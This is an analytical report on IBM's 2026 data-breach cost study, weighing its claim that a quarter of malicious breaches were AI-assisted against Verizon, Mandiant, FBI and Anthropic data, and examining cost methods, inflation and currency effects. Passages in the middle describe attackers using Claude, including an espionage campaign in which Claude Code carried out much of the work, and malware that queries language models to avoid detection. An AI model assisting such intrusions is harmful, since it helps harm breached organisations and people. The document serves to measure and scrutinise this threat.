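The margin calculation gives a range of roughly 10% to 40% for Britain, which includes the published figure for every other country mentioned here. The worldwide figure of 25% is therefore a better guess for any of these countries than its own figure, unless there is a separate reason to think the country is unusual.

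### Critical infrastructure

Under a heading about higher risk to critical infrastructure, IBM reported that 62% of AI-assisted attacks (about 51 of 83) targeted "critical infrastructure sectors", with the highest concentration in financial services and energy. This is evidence of a higher risk only if these sectors made up less than 62% of all the malicious breaches studied. Otherwise, AI-assisted attacks were no more likely than other malicious attacks to hit critical infrastructure.

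The comparison depends on which industries count as critical infrastructure, and IBM's announcement doesn't list them. The company profile at the end names financial services, telecommunications and healthcare as critical infrastructure areas, but only as examples of IBM's customers. Business Insider India's coverage of the 2024 edition listed healthcare, financial services, industrial, technology and energy organisations, but introduced them with "such as", so the list may be incomplete.

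Even that list is broad. IBM's "industrial" category covers chemical processing, engineering and manufacturing companies, and its "technology" category covers software and hardware companies, so a furniture factory or a maker of payroll software could count as critical infrastructure. The five sectors together made up 46% of the organisations in the 2025 report.

Many governments also treat transport and public services as critical, and adding those two sectors brings the total to 58%. Adding communications brings it to 64%, but IBM defines that sector as newspapers, book publishers, and public relations and advertising agencies, not telephone networks.

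The next table shows how the choice of definition changes the result. It assumes that the 2026 sample had the same mix of industries as the 2025 one, which is likely, because Ponemon matches its samples by industry. It also assumes that malicious breaches were equally common in every industry, which is less certain.

| Sectors counted as critical infrastructure | Share of the 2025 sample | AI-assisted share of malicious breaches in these sectors | AI-assisted share in all other sectors |
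|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, financial, industrial, technology, energy | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| The same, plus transport and public sector | 58% | 27% | 23% |
| The same, plus communications | 64% | 24% | 27% |

With the five-sector list, AI-assisted attacks made up nearly twice as large a share of malicious breaches in critical infrastructure as elsewhere, but with the broadest list they made up a slightly smaller share. A random sample of 83 attacks would have a margin of error of about ten points on the 62%, so chance could explain the difference from 58% or 64%, but probably not from 46%. Only the five-sector list has a link to an IBM report, which somewhat supports IBM's claim of higher risk. The claim still isn't reliable without a published definition of critical infrastructure.

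Some coverage attributes the whole 62% to financial services and energy. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data security products, says that the two together "accounted for 62% of all AI-driven breaches studied". Security Management reads the figure the same way. This contradicts both IBM's announcement and ComplexDiscovery's account of the full report. The two sectors made up 22% of the 2025 sample, and the same share in 2026 would mean about 73 malicious breaches. If 51 of those were AI-assisted, the AI-assisted share would be 70% in finance and energy and 12% everywhere else, a difference IBM would very likely have put in its headline.

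IBM doesn't explain what it means by the "highest concentration" in these two sectors. If it means the largest number of attacks, finance could come first just because Ponemon recruits so many banks, insurers and investment firms, which were the largest group in the 2025 sample, at 14%. Energy companies made up 8% of that sample, less than industrial, professional services or technology companies, so sample size doesn't explain their place near the top as easily. It may reflect a real difference in how often attackers used AI.

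## What other evidence says about attackers' use of AI

IBM's one-in-four figure comes from asking breached organisations whether the attacker used AI. Other evidence comes from investigators, who examine what attackers left behind, from governments, which collect reports from victims, and from AI companies, which can read what criminals asked their models to do. None of these sources offers a share directly comparable with IBM's 25%, and the nearest equivalents vary widely. For ransomware alone, published figures range from 0.4% to 81%, mostly because the people counting used very different rules.

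### Investigators' case files

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has the largest set of cases. The American telecoms company analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, using records from almost a hundred contributors such as forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised obtained the data, which is a narrower definition than IBM's.

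Verizon's researchers record who carried out each attack, the methods they used and what they targeted. These records contain little evidence of AI, and the researchers wondered whether victims could tell when an attacker had used it. So they got data from Anthropic on 793 attackers it had caught misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026.

In the data, each attacker's requests were matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%.

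Verizon then looked for signs of this in its own breach records and found none for phishing. Phishing's share of the ways into victims' networks has barely changed in several years, even though the company had reported a year earlier that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled. The researchers suggest that AI can raise a poor writer's English to a decent standard without fooling more people. The flat share is imperfect evidence, because phishing breaches could have increased at the same rate as all the others. Exploitation of software flaws, however, rose to 31% of breaches and became the most common way in. That is why Verizon found attackers' use of AI for it "concerning", though nobody knows how many of those breaches involved AI.

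The researchers also tested whether attackers used AI for anything unusual. For each technique that Claude had helped with, they counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that used it. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI mainly automates and scales up methods that defenders already know how to detect, though it warned that progress in AI might make this assessment obsolete by publication.

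Verizon makes stronger claims about AI in its publicity than in its analysis. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours and is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". On the opening page of the report, it recommends "Refinement, not revolution".

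Verizon and ThaiCERT have also each misstated one of the report's numbers. Verizon's web page for the report says that generative AI now supports 15 techniques in total, but 15 is the median number per attacker. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 482 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's own analysis of much the same data. The title of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) gives 31% as the share of breaches in which AI assisted the attack, but 31% is the share that began with any software flaw, with or without AI. A reader who saw that figure beside IBM's 25% could easily think the two measure the same thing.

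*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, carried out for clients in 2025. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the firm doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures.

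Mandiant's finding seems to contradict IBM's because Mandiant applies a stricter test. Mandiant accepts in its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) that attackers have increasingly adopted AI for "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. But if a criminal uses a chatbot to prepare a phone script and then talks a careless help desk into resetting a password, IBM would count the resulting breach as AI-assisted, while Mandiant could reasonably attribute it to human failure.

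The *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), from IBM's own team of investigators, leads with a 44% increase in attacks that began with a public-facing application, meaning software that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a company's website. Readers may confuse this figure with those in the breach study, but it doesn't measure AI use. IBM has explained the increase in two different ways. In a press release with "AI-Driven Attacks are Escalating" in its title, IBM (2026) attributed it largely to missing authentication controls and to AI-enabled discovery of flaws. On the web page for the index, IBM attributes it to supply-chain attacks and doesn't mention AI.

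Both explanations could be partly right, but IBM gives no breakdown, so the 44% can't be used to estimate how many attackers used AI. Exploitation was also common before AI could plausibly have been the reason. Kutscher notes that it has been the most common way attackers get into the systems of Mandiant's clients for six years in a row, starting well before ChatGPT was released.

The index's other prominent AI figure is the more than 300,000 stolen ChatGPT logins found for sale. It measures theft of access to AI tools, not AI-assisted attacks, and IBM found that none of the logins still worked.

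### Victims' reports to governments

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, most of them from individuals. It began labelling complaints as AI-related in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The table uses counts from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment.

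| Type of complaint | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

The data breach row is closest to IBM's subject. If a quarter of the victims in that row had reported an AI-assisted attack, there would have been about 990 AI-related complaints instead of 60.

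Much of the gap probably comes from how each source collected reports of AI use. The FBI's figures cover what PPC Land calls "schemes referencing AI", so they depend on whether complainants mentioned AI, and many people file a complaint before anyone has investigated. Ponemon's interviewers asked directly about AI, and the staff they interviewed already knew how the breach had turned out. A direct question will produce more yes answers, some correct and some based only on suspicion.

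The pattern across crimes also suggests that complainants often miss criminals' use of AI. Business email compromise relies on convincing messages, which language models write well, yet only one complaint in 180 mentions AI. The share is highest in investment fraud, where victims may have seen a fake video of a celebrity. But some of those complaints may mention AI only because a fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program that didn't exist.

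The FBI agrees that its count is too low, but one of its arguments doesn't support that conclusion. AI-related investment fraud cost victims $632 million, while all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion. The FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The same gap would exist if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

The crime types in the FBI's AI table add up to about 13,500 complaints, which leaves some 8,900 AI-related complaints without a listed type. A few of these may concern data breaches. Even if the true number were twice the 60 in the table, AI-related complaints would make up only 3% of data breach complaints.

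Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, surveys organisations whether or not anyone has attacked them. Researchers collected answers for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. Computer Weekly reports that 43% of businesses, 28% of charities and 69% of large firms had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. The survey has a new section on AI, but it covers organisations' own adoption of the technology, according to Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, so it can't be used to check the 22% of malicious British breaches that IBM classed as AI-assisted. Multiplying the 22% by the 43% would not give the share of British businesses that suffered an AI-assisted breach, because the 43% includes attacks that never led to a breach.

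ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that the survey's figure for impersonation fell to 12%, from 17% in 2023, and its figure for ransomware fell to 1%, from 3% a year earlier. If deepfakes were adding many new attacks, impersonation should have risen. The fall fits better with criminals using AI in place of older methods. It could also mean that deepfakes are still too rare among ordinary businesses to affect the total, since most British businesses are small and a fake chief financial officer is mainly a threat to large ones.

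*UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that some security specialists think the survey misses AI's growing part in attacks, and that its stable headline numbers hide a decline in resilience. They could be right about AI, but the headline numbers are not evidence of this because they cover attacks of every kind.

### AI developers' records

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts has the best evidence that AI was used, because the company could read the requests. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much Claude could contribute to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

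Nearly all of this increase was a move from low risk to medium. In the version of the data that Verizon received, less than 1% of attackers had a high or critical rating. From the first half of the year to the second, requests for help developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and those for phishing by 8.6%, while requests for help finding accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. This suggests that more attackers were using Claude after breaking in. But over the whole year, only 54 of the 832 attackers used it to move from one system to another inside a network.

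The study is weaker evidence that AI-assisted attacks are growing overall. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they don't give the number of accounts in each half of the year, and they studied only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Improvements in Claude could also have contributed, since the same request can lead to more harm when the model is more capable.

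This kind of record can't show what share of attacks use AI, because every account in it used AI. The study also doesn't report how many of the accounts led to a breach.

Google's threat researchers have described individual malware programs that use AI. Kutscher mentions two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while they run, in order to avoid detection. A third, QUIETVAULT, looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search for configuration files. These discoveries show that such malware exists, but not how common it is.

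Verizon's findings about AI come from Anthropic's records and cover all but the last month of the period that Anthropic's own findings cover, so the two are not independent sources.

### A withdrawn study of ransomware

The highest figure in circulation came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), whose summary states that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers at MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security wrote the working paper.

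The team started with 2,811 recorded attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to gangs that it considered "AI-enabled". It listed eight such gangs, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so it counted every attack by those gangs without evidence that the attack itself involved AI. The result therefore depends on very few decisions. Without LockBit, which accounted for 815 attacks, the share would fall from 81% to 52%.

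Some of the supporting evidence was poor. The list's source for Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period under study. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

News sites repeated the number for months. In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind wrote that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic rested on comprehensive, real-world data. Specialists later criticised the method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the authors had no evidence for labelling nearly every major gang as an AI user. Beaumont also objected that they described Emotet as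 AI-driven, though that malware had not existed for many years. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology.

MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website, and Techzine reported that a revised version was on the way. Siegel replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's title includes the words "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", which presents the share as already measured. The withdrawal isn't evidence that ransomware gangs avoid AI.

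IBM's method is better in one important respect, because Ponemon asked about the particular breach rather than the attacker's reputation. But like the paper, it sets no minimum for how much AI use counts and gives outsiders no way to check the individual classifications.

### Why the numbers differ

| Source | What it counts | Evidence of AI use | Main figure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
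| IBM's breach study | About 331 malicious breaches | Victims' answers to a direct question | 25% AI-assisted | AI use that victims couldn't see |
| Verizon | Over 22,000 confirmed breaches | Anthropic's data on 793 attackers | Under 2.5% of AI-assisted techniques were rare | No link between the AI data and the breaches |
| Mandiant | Intrusions that it investigated in 2025 | Investigators' findings | No share given | AI use before the break-in |
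| IBM's X-Force index | Attacks that its team observed in 2025 | IBM's explanation of a trend | 44% more attacks through public-facing applications | How many of these involved AI |
| FBI | 3,963 complaints about data breaches | Complainants' own mentions of AI | 1.5% AI-related | Victims who didn't notice or mention AI |
| DSIT | British organisations, attacked or not | None | 43% of businesses had a breach or attack | Attackers' tools |
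| Guru and colleagues | 832 accounts banned from Claude | Attackers' requests | Medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% | Attackers who used other models or none |
| Siegel and colleagues (withdrawn) | 2,811 ransomware attacks | The gang's supposed use of AI | 81% by "AI-enabled" gangs | Whether AI played any part in a given attack |

Most of these differences come from definitions or methods. The 81% is based on which gangs use AI, the 25% on which breaches involved it, and the 1.5% on what people wrote on a complaint form, so all three could in principle be correct for the same set of crimes. If a gang used AI in one attack out of ten, the MIT paper would count all ten, IBM's study could count only that one, and the FBI would label it only if the victim mentioned AI.

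That explanation fits the social engineering figures less well. Deepfakes and AI-generated phishing together made up about 51 of IBM's AI-assisted attacks, or 15% of the malicious breaches in its sample. In Verizon's records, all social engineering, with or without AI, played a role in 21% of breaches. In Mandiant's, 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing, a total of 17%. If IBM's sample resembled theirs, AI would have featured in about three-quarters of social engineering attacks by Verizon's figures and nine in ten by Mandiant's, and the victims would have recognised it every time.

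Attackers could plausibly have used AI in a quarter of breaches, but it isn't plausible that victims noticed it that often. Part of the explanation is that IBM's sample seems to include more social engineering than Mandiant's, since phishing by phone call or text message alone featured in 17% of IBM's attacks. Mandiant's 17% is also somewhat low because it leaves out other tricks, such as fake verification pages. But some of IBM's respondents may well have reported ordinary fraudulent phone calls as deepfakes. A help-desk worker who has never met the executive can't tell whether an impostor used a cloned voice.

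### Whether AI has changed attacks or only sped them up

People who think AI has already transformed attacks have better evidence than the withdrawn paper. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). The median account sought help with 16 techniques, a range they say might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation five years ago. If less skilled people can now do work that once took experts, the number of capable attackers could grow quickly even without new methods.

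They also identify a gap in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue Verizon relied on to conclude that little was new. It has entries for separate techniques but none for an AI agent that links them and decides what to do next. The Chinese espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, yet it received the maximum risk score because Claude did so much of the work. An operation like that could look ordinary by Verizon's test, which counts how common each technique is.

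Many of the people who investigate breaches take the other side. Beaumont wrote, in a post quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that serious incident response companies all name "the classics" as the ways in, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. Verizon and Mandiant report much the same, and IBM does too, in a way. Mark Hughes, who leads IBM's cybersecurity services, said in the company's announcement of the X-Force index that attackers "aren't reinventing playbooks, they're speeding them up with AI".

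This is strong evidence against the idea that AI has opened new ways into organisations, but weaker evidence about how many attackers use it. An investigator who finds that an intruder exploited an unpatched device usually cannot tell from that whether a person or a model found the flaw and wrote the code.

Faster attacks aren't always a sign of AI, either. According to Kutscher, the median time between a first break-in and a second criminal group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation between the groups, with the first now installing the second's malware during the original break-in.

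Both camps accept that attackers commonly use AI and that it mostly helps them with known methods, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. It is still unclear how soon attacks run largely by AI agents will become routine, and these sources are too old to settle that. Verizon's cases end in October 2025, Mandiant's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in March 2026, and the models available to attackers have improved a great deal since then.

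### Support for the level and the direction

These sources neither confirm nor refute that a quarter of malicious breaches involved AI. The FBI's 1.5% is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out people who didn't notice AI or didn't mention it, and the 81% doesn't measure attacks. Mandiant's experience and Anthropic's records both fit the earlier point that a strict definition of AI assistance would give a lower share and a loose one a higher share. IBM's figure falls somewhere between, but almost any figure would, so this is only weak support for it.

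The rise in attackers' use of AI has better support. Mandiant's investigators saw attackers increasingly adopt AI during 2025, Verizon had already reported that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled, and Anthropic found more attackers using Claude for riskier work. Each of these observations has weaknesses, but mostly not the same ones as IBM's survey. None of the other sources has measured the AI-assisted share of breaches two years running, so the 56% rise comes from IBM's figures alone. If the FBI keeps its AI label, its next annual report will offer the first official year-on-year comparison, though growing awareness of AI could inflate any increase it shows, too.

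## How the study puts a price on a breach

IBM also reports that AI-assisted breaches cost $6 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. Companies don't record the cost of a breach in a single account, so Ponemon has to assemble each organisation's total from what its staff remember and estimate. IBM's 2025 report describes the method.

### From an interview to a dollar figure

Ponemon uses activity-based costing, which means listing the activities that a breach sets off and working out what each one cost. Ordinary accounts show what a company spent on salaries or consultants, but not how much of that went toward a particular breach. If two security engineers who each cost $10,000 a month spend three months working only on investigating a breach, this method assigns $60,000 to the breach, even though the company would have paid the engineers anyway.

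The researchers start from a fixed list of activities that they chose after discussions with experts. For each activity, interviewees mark the cost on a number line that runs from a low amount to a high one. They then separately estimate indirect and opportunity costs, such as the time of the company's own staff and the customers it failed to win. The researchers check each set of answers for consistency and completeness, convert the amounts into dollars and average them across organisations. They leave out very small and very large breaches.

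IBM says the number line protects confidentiality and leads more organisations to answer. A finance head who would refuse to hand over an invoice may be willing to mark a scale. But the marks are imprecise. On a ten-centimetre line from zero to $2 million, each millimetre represents $20,000. The end points could also influence the answers, since people tend to avoid the extremes of a scale.

Averaging over 602 organisations removes much of the random error in these estimates, but not an error that most interviewees share. If people generally overestimate what a breach cost them, the average will be too high however many of them Ponemon interviews.

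### What the money goes on

The costs fall into four groups. The amounts here are from the 2025 report, in which the average breach cost $4.44 million.

| Cost group | What it includes | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic investigation, audits, crisis management, briefings for executives and the board | $1.47 million | 33% |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers and the cost of replacing them, damage to reputation | $1.38 million | 31% |
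| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, new accounts or cards, lawyers, discounts, fines | $1.20 million | 27% |
| Notification | Messages to the people affected, dealings with regulators, outside experts | $0.39 million | 9% |

According to SecureWorld, detection and lost business together came to about $3.18 million in the 2026 report. That is about 64% of the total, roughly the same share as a year earlier.

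On its web page for the 2026 report, IBM attributes the record average to higher costs for detection and escalation and for lost business. Those two groups accounted for about $0.33 million of the $0.55 million increase. But they grew by about 12%, while the other two groups, which include fines, lawyers and notification letters, grew by about 14%. Detection and lost business contributed most of the increase mainly because they already made up most of the cost.

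The mix of costs varies a good deal from place to place. IBM's *Average Data Breach Cost in the Middle East Reaches $8 Million* (2026) puts lost business there at $3.57 million, or 45% of the total, and detection at only $1.9 million. TechCentral (2025) reported that detection was the largest group in South Africa a year earlier, at R17.5 million, ahead of lost business at R13.1 million. Some of this variation may come from real differences in how customers react, and some just from who took part in the study.

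### Bills and estimates

Only some of these costs appear on an invoice. Outside forensics firms, lawyers, telephone hotline operators and credit monitoring suppliers all send bills, and a regulator's fine is a definite sum once it is set. An interviewee with access to the accounts could in principle give an exact figure for these items, though the number line still makes the answer approximate.

Staff time is less definite. The organisation did pay its employees, but somebody has to judge how much of their work went into the breach. This affects detection costs most, because they cover both outside and in-house investigators. The 63% for detection and lost business is therefore not a measure of how much of the total cost is guesswork.

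Lost business is the least certain of the four groups. IBM describes its figure for lost customers as an "extrapolated value", and such a figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. For example, a phone company with 100,000 customers might normally lose 10% of them a year, but lose 12% in the year after a breach. If each of the 2,000 extra departures costs it $300 in future profit, the loss is $600,000. If a competitor's price cut caused half of those departures, the breach cost only $300,000 in lost business. If the finance department attributes all 2,000 to the breach but counts future revenue of $1,500 per customer instead of profit, the figure becomes $3 million.

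The last of these choices matters for downtime too, because the 2025 report lists "revenue losses due to system downtime" among the costs. A retailer whose website fails for a day loses less than the full value of the missing sales, because it keeps the stock and some shoppers come back the next morning.

Interviewees also have to forecast the legal costs of recent breaches, because lawsuits and regulators' investigations can take years. The 2026 report appeared in July and covers breaches up to February.

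ComplexDiscovery is right to stress that the costs are extrapolated and don't come from financial records. They can still be useful, because a company that counted only its invoices would miss real losses, and lost customers may well be the largest of them. But close to a third of the average cost is an estimate of what would have happened without the breach, which no auditor could confirm.

The study omits some costs. Ransom payments, which can be the largest single payment in a ransomware attack, don't appear in the 2025 list of activities. The list also leaves out spending on data governance technology in response to privacy laws, because IBM doesn't regard this as a direct cost of a breach. The study measures costs to the breached organisation, so it doesn't count the losses of people whose identities criminals later misuse.

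### A record, but not by much

The average of $4.99 million is the highest in the report's 21 editions and 12% above the 2025 average of $4.44 million. Security Management instead gives $6 million as the new average and $4.99 million as the old one, which would be a 20% rise.

The increase looks larger when measured from 2025, which was an unusually low year. The average was $4.88 million in 2024, so the record is only 2% higher than it was then. None of these amounts is adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by about 3% a year, roughly the American rate over the period, $4.88 million in 2024 was worth about $5.18 million in 2026 money, and the average cost of a breach fell by nearly 4% in real terms.

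The result is similar over a longer period. The average breach in IBM's study cost $3.86 million in 2018, and that figure has since risen by 29%, close to the rise in American consumer prices. After inflation, the average breach costs about what it did eight years ago, though the cost dipped and recovered in between.

Slower responses don't seem to explain the latest rise either. SecureWorld concludes from the report that breach cost is now "primarily a speed problem", and slow breaches do cost more: $5.65 million for those that lasted over 200 days, against $4.32 million for shorter ones. The 2025 figures were $5.01 million and $3.87 million. The overall average must lie between the two, and its position shows how many breaches were slow. Writing s for the share that lasted over 200 days:

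4.99 = 5.65 × s + 4.32 × (1 − s)

This gives s = 0.50, and the same calculation for 2025 also gives 0.50, so about half the breaches were slow in both years. The cost rose by 13% for slow breaches and 12% for quick ones.

When costs rise by a similar percentage in quick and slow breaches, and in every group of expenses, a single cause may be affecting all of them. General inflation is one possibility. Another is the choice of participants, because Ponemon recruits a new set each year and American breaches cost far more than others. Replacing six organisations from elsewhere with six American ones would raise the global average by about $0.07 million, an eighth of the increase. A third possibility is the exchange rate, whose effect can be roughly estimated from the published figures.

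### How much of the rise is currency

Most of the organisations in the study don't keep their accounts in dollars. For the 2025 report, the researchers converted local amounts to dollars at the rates the US Federal Reserve published on 1 March 2025, so they applied one day's rates to costs that organisations had run up over many months.

The 2025 figures for Germany and for the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) imply an exchange rate of $1.04 to the euro, and the 2026 figures imply $1.16. A German breach that cost the same number of euros in both years would therefore appear about 11% more expensive in dollars in 2026.

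The dollar figures in IBM's announcements depend on the exchange rate used. IBM's *Kosten von Datenlecks sinken in Deutschland erstmals seit fünf Jahren* (2025) gives the average German cost as €3.87 million, or about $4.03 million. *One in four data breaches is enabled by AI* (2026), Silicon Saxony's reprint of the following year's announcement, converts the same €3.87 million at a more recent rate and gives about $4.42 million.

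The next table compares the change in local currency with the change in dollars. Dollar figures marked "about" are conversions at $1.16 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound. The pound rate is the one Infosecurity Magazine used in July 2026, so the British figure is the least certain.

| Place | Local cost, 2025 | Local cost, 2026 | Local change | Dollar cost, 2025 | Dollar cost, 2026 | Dollar change |
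|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €3.87 million | €4.25 million | +10% | $4.03 million | $4.93 million | +22% |
| Italy | €3.31 million | €3.55 million | +7% | $3.44 million | about $4.12 million | +20% |
| Benelux | €6.00 million | €6.35 million | +6% | $6.24 million | $7.37 million | +18% |
| France | €3.59 million | €3.49 million | −3% | $3.73 million | about $4.05 million | +9% |
| Britain | £3.29 million | £3.13 million | −5% | $4.14 million | about $4.16 million | under +1% |

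In France and Britain, the cost of a breach fell in local currency but rose in dollars. In its British announcement, IBM credits the fall in pounds to investments in resilience, detection and response, while in its global announcement it describes breaches as increasingly expensive.

Exchange rates can also distort a trend over several years. IBM's Benelux announcement gives a cost of €5.45 million for 2024, so costs there rose by 10% in the first year and 6% in the second. In dollars, they rose by 6% and then 18%. The dollar figures therefore show cost growth speeding up sharply when it had slowed in euros.

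To estimate the effect on the global average, one needs to know how much weight each country has. The 2025 report gives every country's share of the sample. Multiplying those shares by the national averages reproduces that year's $4.44 million, so the global figure does behave like a simple average over organisations. If the shares were similar in 2026, each country's currency effect is:

share of sample × local cost in 2026 × change in the exchange rate

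For Germany, this is 0.07 × €4.25 million × $0.12, or about $0.036 million. The four places in the table that use the euro total about $0.12 million, and Britain adds $0.02 million. So the euro and the pound probably account for about a quarter of the $0.55 million increase, or three of the 12 percentage points.

The effect of the other currencies is harder to estimate. Nine other countries and regions, including Japan, India and Brazil, contributed about a third of the 2025 average. If their currencies moved by 5% against the dollar on average, that would raise or lower the 2025 average by about $0.08 million. Exchange rates would therefore explain between a tenth and two-fifths of the rise in total, and a quarter is a reasonable middle guess.

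Currency conversion therefore doesn't explain most of the increase. Costs in the United States, which need no conversion, rose from $10.22 million to $11.5 million. The country makes up 11% of the sample, so this rise alone would account for another quarter of the global increase. Costs rose by about 10% in the Middle East group, which consists of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries fix their currencies to the dollar. In India, IBM reports a 16% rise measured in rupees.

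Canada's rise was much smaller. IBM's *Canada's Data Breach Costs Hit Record High as Attacks Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports a record CA$7.11 million, up 2% from the CA$6.98 million that Deschamps (2026) gives for the previous year in *Average Canadian data breach costs and detection times are rising*. That increase is about the rate of inflation. The average Canadian breach also exposed 8% more records than the year before, so the cost per record fell.

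*Data breach costs jump in SE Asia* (Zapanta, 2026) reports that the average cost of a breach in Southeast Asia rose 12%, from $3.67 million to $4.12 million. Because this is a dollar average over 26 organisations in six countries with different currencies, the effect of exchange rates can't be separated from changes in local costs.

The 2025 report warns that currency conversion had "deflated" costs outside the United States, and says that the researchers kept the method for consistency with earlier years. It adds that this may affect only the global analysis, because country results appear in local currencies. However, its table of countries is in dollars. A strong dollar made foreign breaches look cheap in 2025, and part of the rise in 2026 is that effect reversing.

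### Percentages that come out too low

Several percentages in the 2026 report don't match the amounts next to them. For example, the report gives the American increase as both 13%, which is correct, and 11%. Baker Donelson repeated the 11% figure, and Alston & Bird give 14%.

The 11% probably comes from dividing by the wrong number. A percentage increase is the change divided by the earlier figure. Here the change is $1.28 million, and dividing it by the later figure, $11.5 million, gives 11%. The same mistake would explain four other published percentages, but it doesn't explain two of those in the table.

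| Comparison | From | To | Published | Divided by the first figure (correct) | Divided by the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10.22 million | $11.5 million | 11% | 13% | 11% |
| Germany | $4.03 million | $4.93 million | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| South Africa | $2.37 million | $3.04 million | 22% | 28% | 22% |
| Data stored on an organisation's own premises | $4.01 million | $4.56 million | 12% | 14% | 12% |
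| Global average compared with model inversion attacks | $4.99 million | $6.07 million | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| Benelux | $6.24 million | $7.37 million | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Global average | $4.44 million | $4.99 million | 12% | 12% | 11% |

ComplexDiscovery noticed that the 18% for model inversion was wrong and that no average in the report would produce it. Dividing by the second figure gives 18%. This is an inference, and IBM hasn't confirmed any of it, but five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Benelux figure fits neither method and may be a separate error.

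The mistake affects only part of the report. IBM calculated the 12% rise in the global average correctly, and the 2025 edition's percentages for the United States, Germany and Italy were also correct. The mistake looks careless rather than self-serving, because it makes the increases look smaller than they were.

### Why the average is far from typical

An average can be a poor guide to what a breach usually costs, even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose nine companies each lose $500,000 in a breach and a tenth company loses $45.4 million. The average loss is $4.99 million, though no company lost close to that amount. The median, or middle value, is $500,000.

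Real breach costs have this lopsided shape because a loss can't fall below zero but has almost no upper limit. Most organisations pay for an investigation, some legal advice and notification letters. A few face long shutdowns, mass lawsuits and departing customers at once, and their combined losses can exceed those of all the others.

Leaving out the largest breaches makes IBM's average lower and steadier. If Ponemon had added a single $1 billion breach to the 602 in the 2026 report, the average would have risen from $4.99 million to $6.64 million. Leaving out very small breaches raises the average. IBM's figure is therefore a sensible measure of the average cost of medium-sized breaches at organisations that agreed to take part, but not of the cost of breaches in general.

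American costs pull up the global average, so a German or Japanese company that budgets for that average would be using an inflated number. In the 2025 report, American organisations made up 11% of the sample but about a quarter of the total cost. Twelve of the 16 countries and regions, with 72% of the organisations, had averages below the global one.

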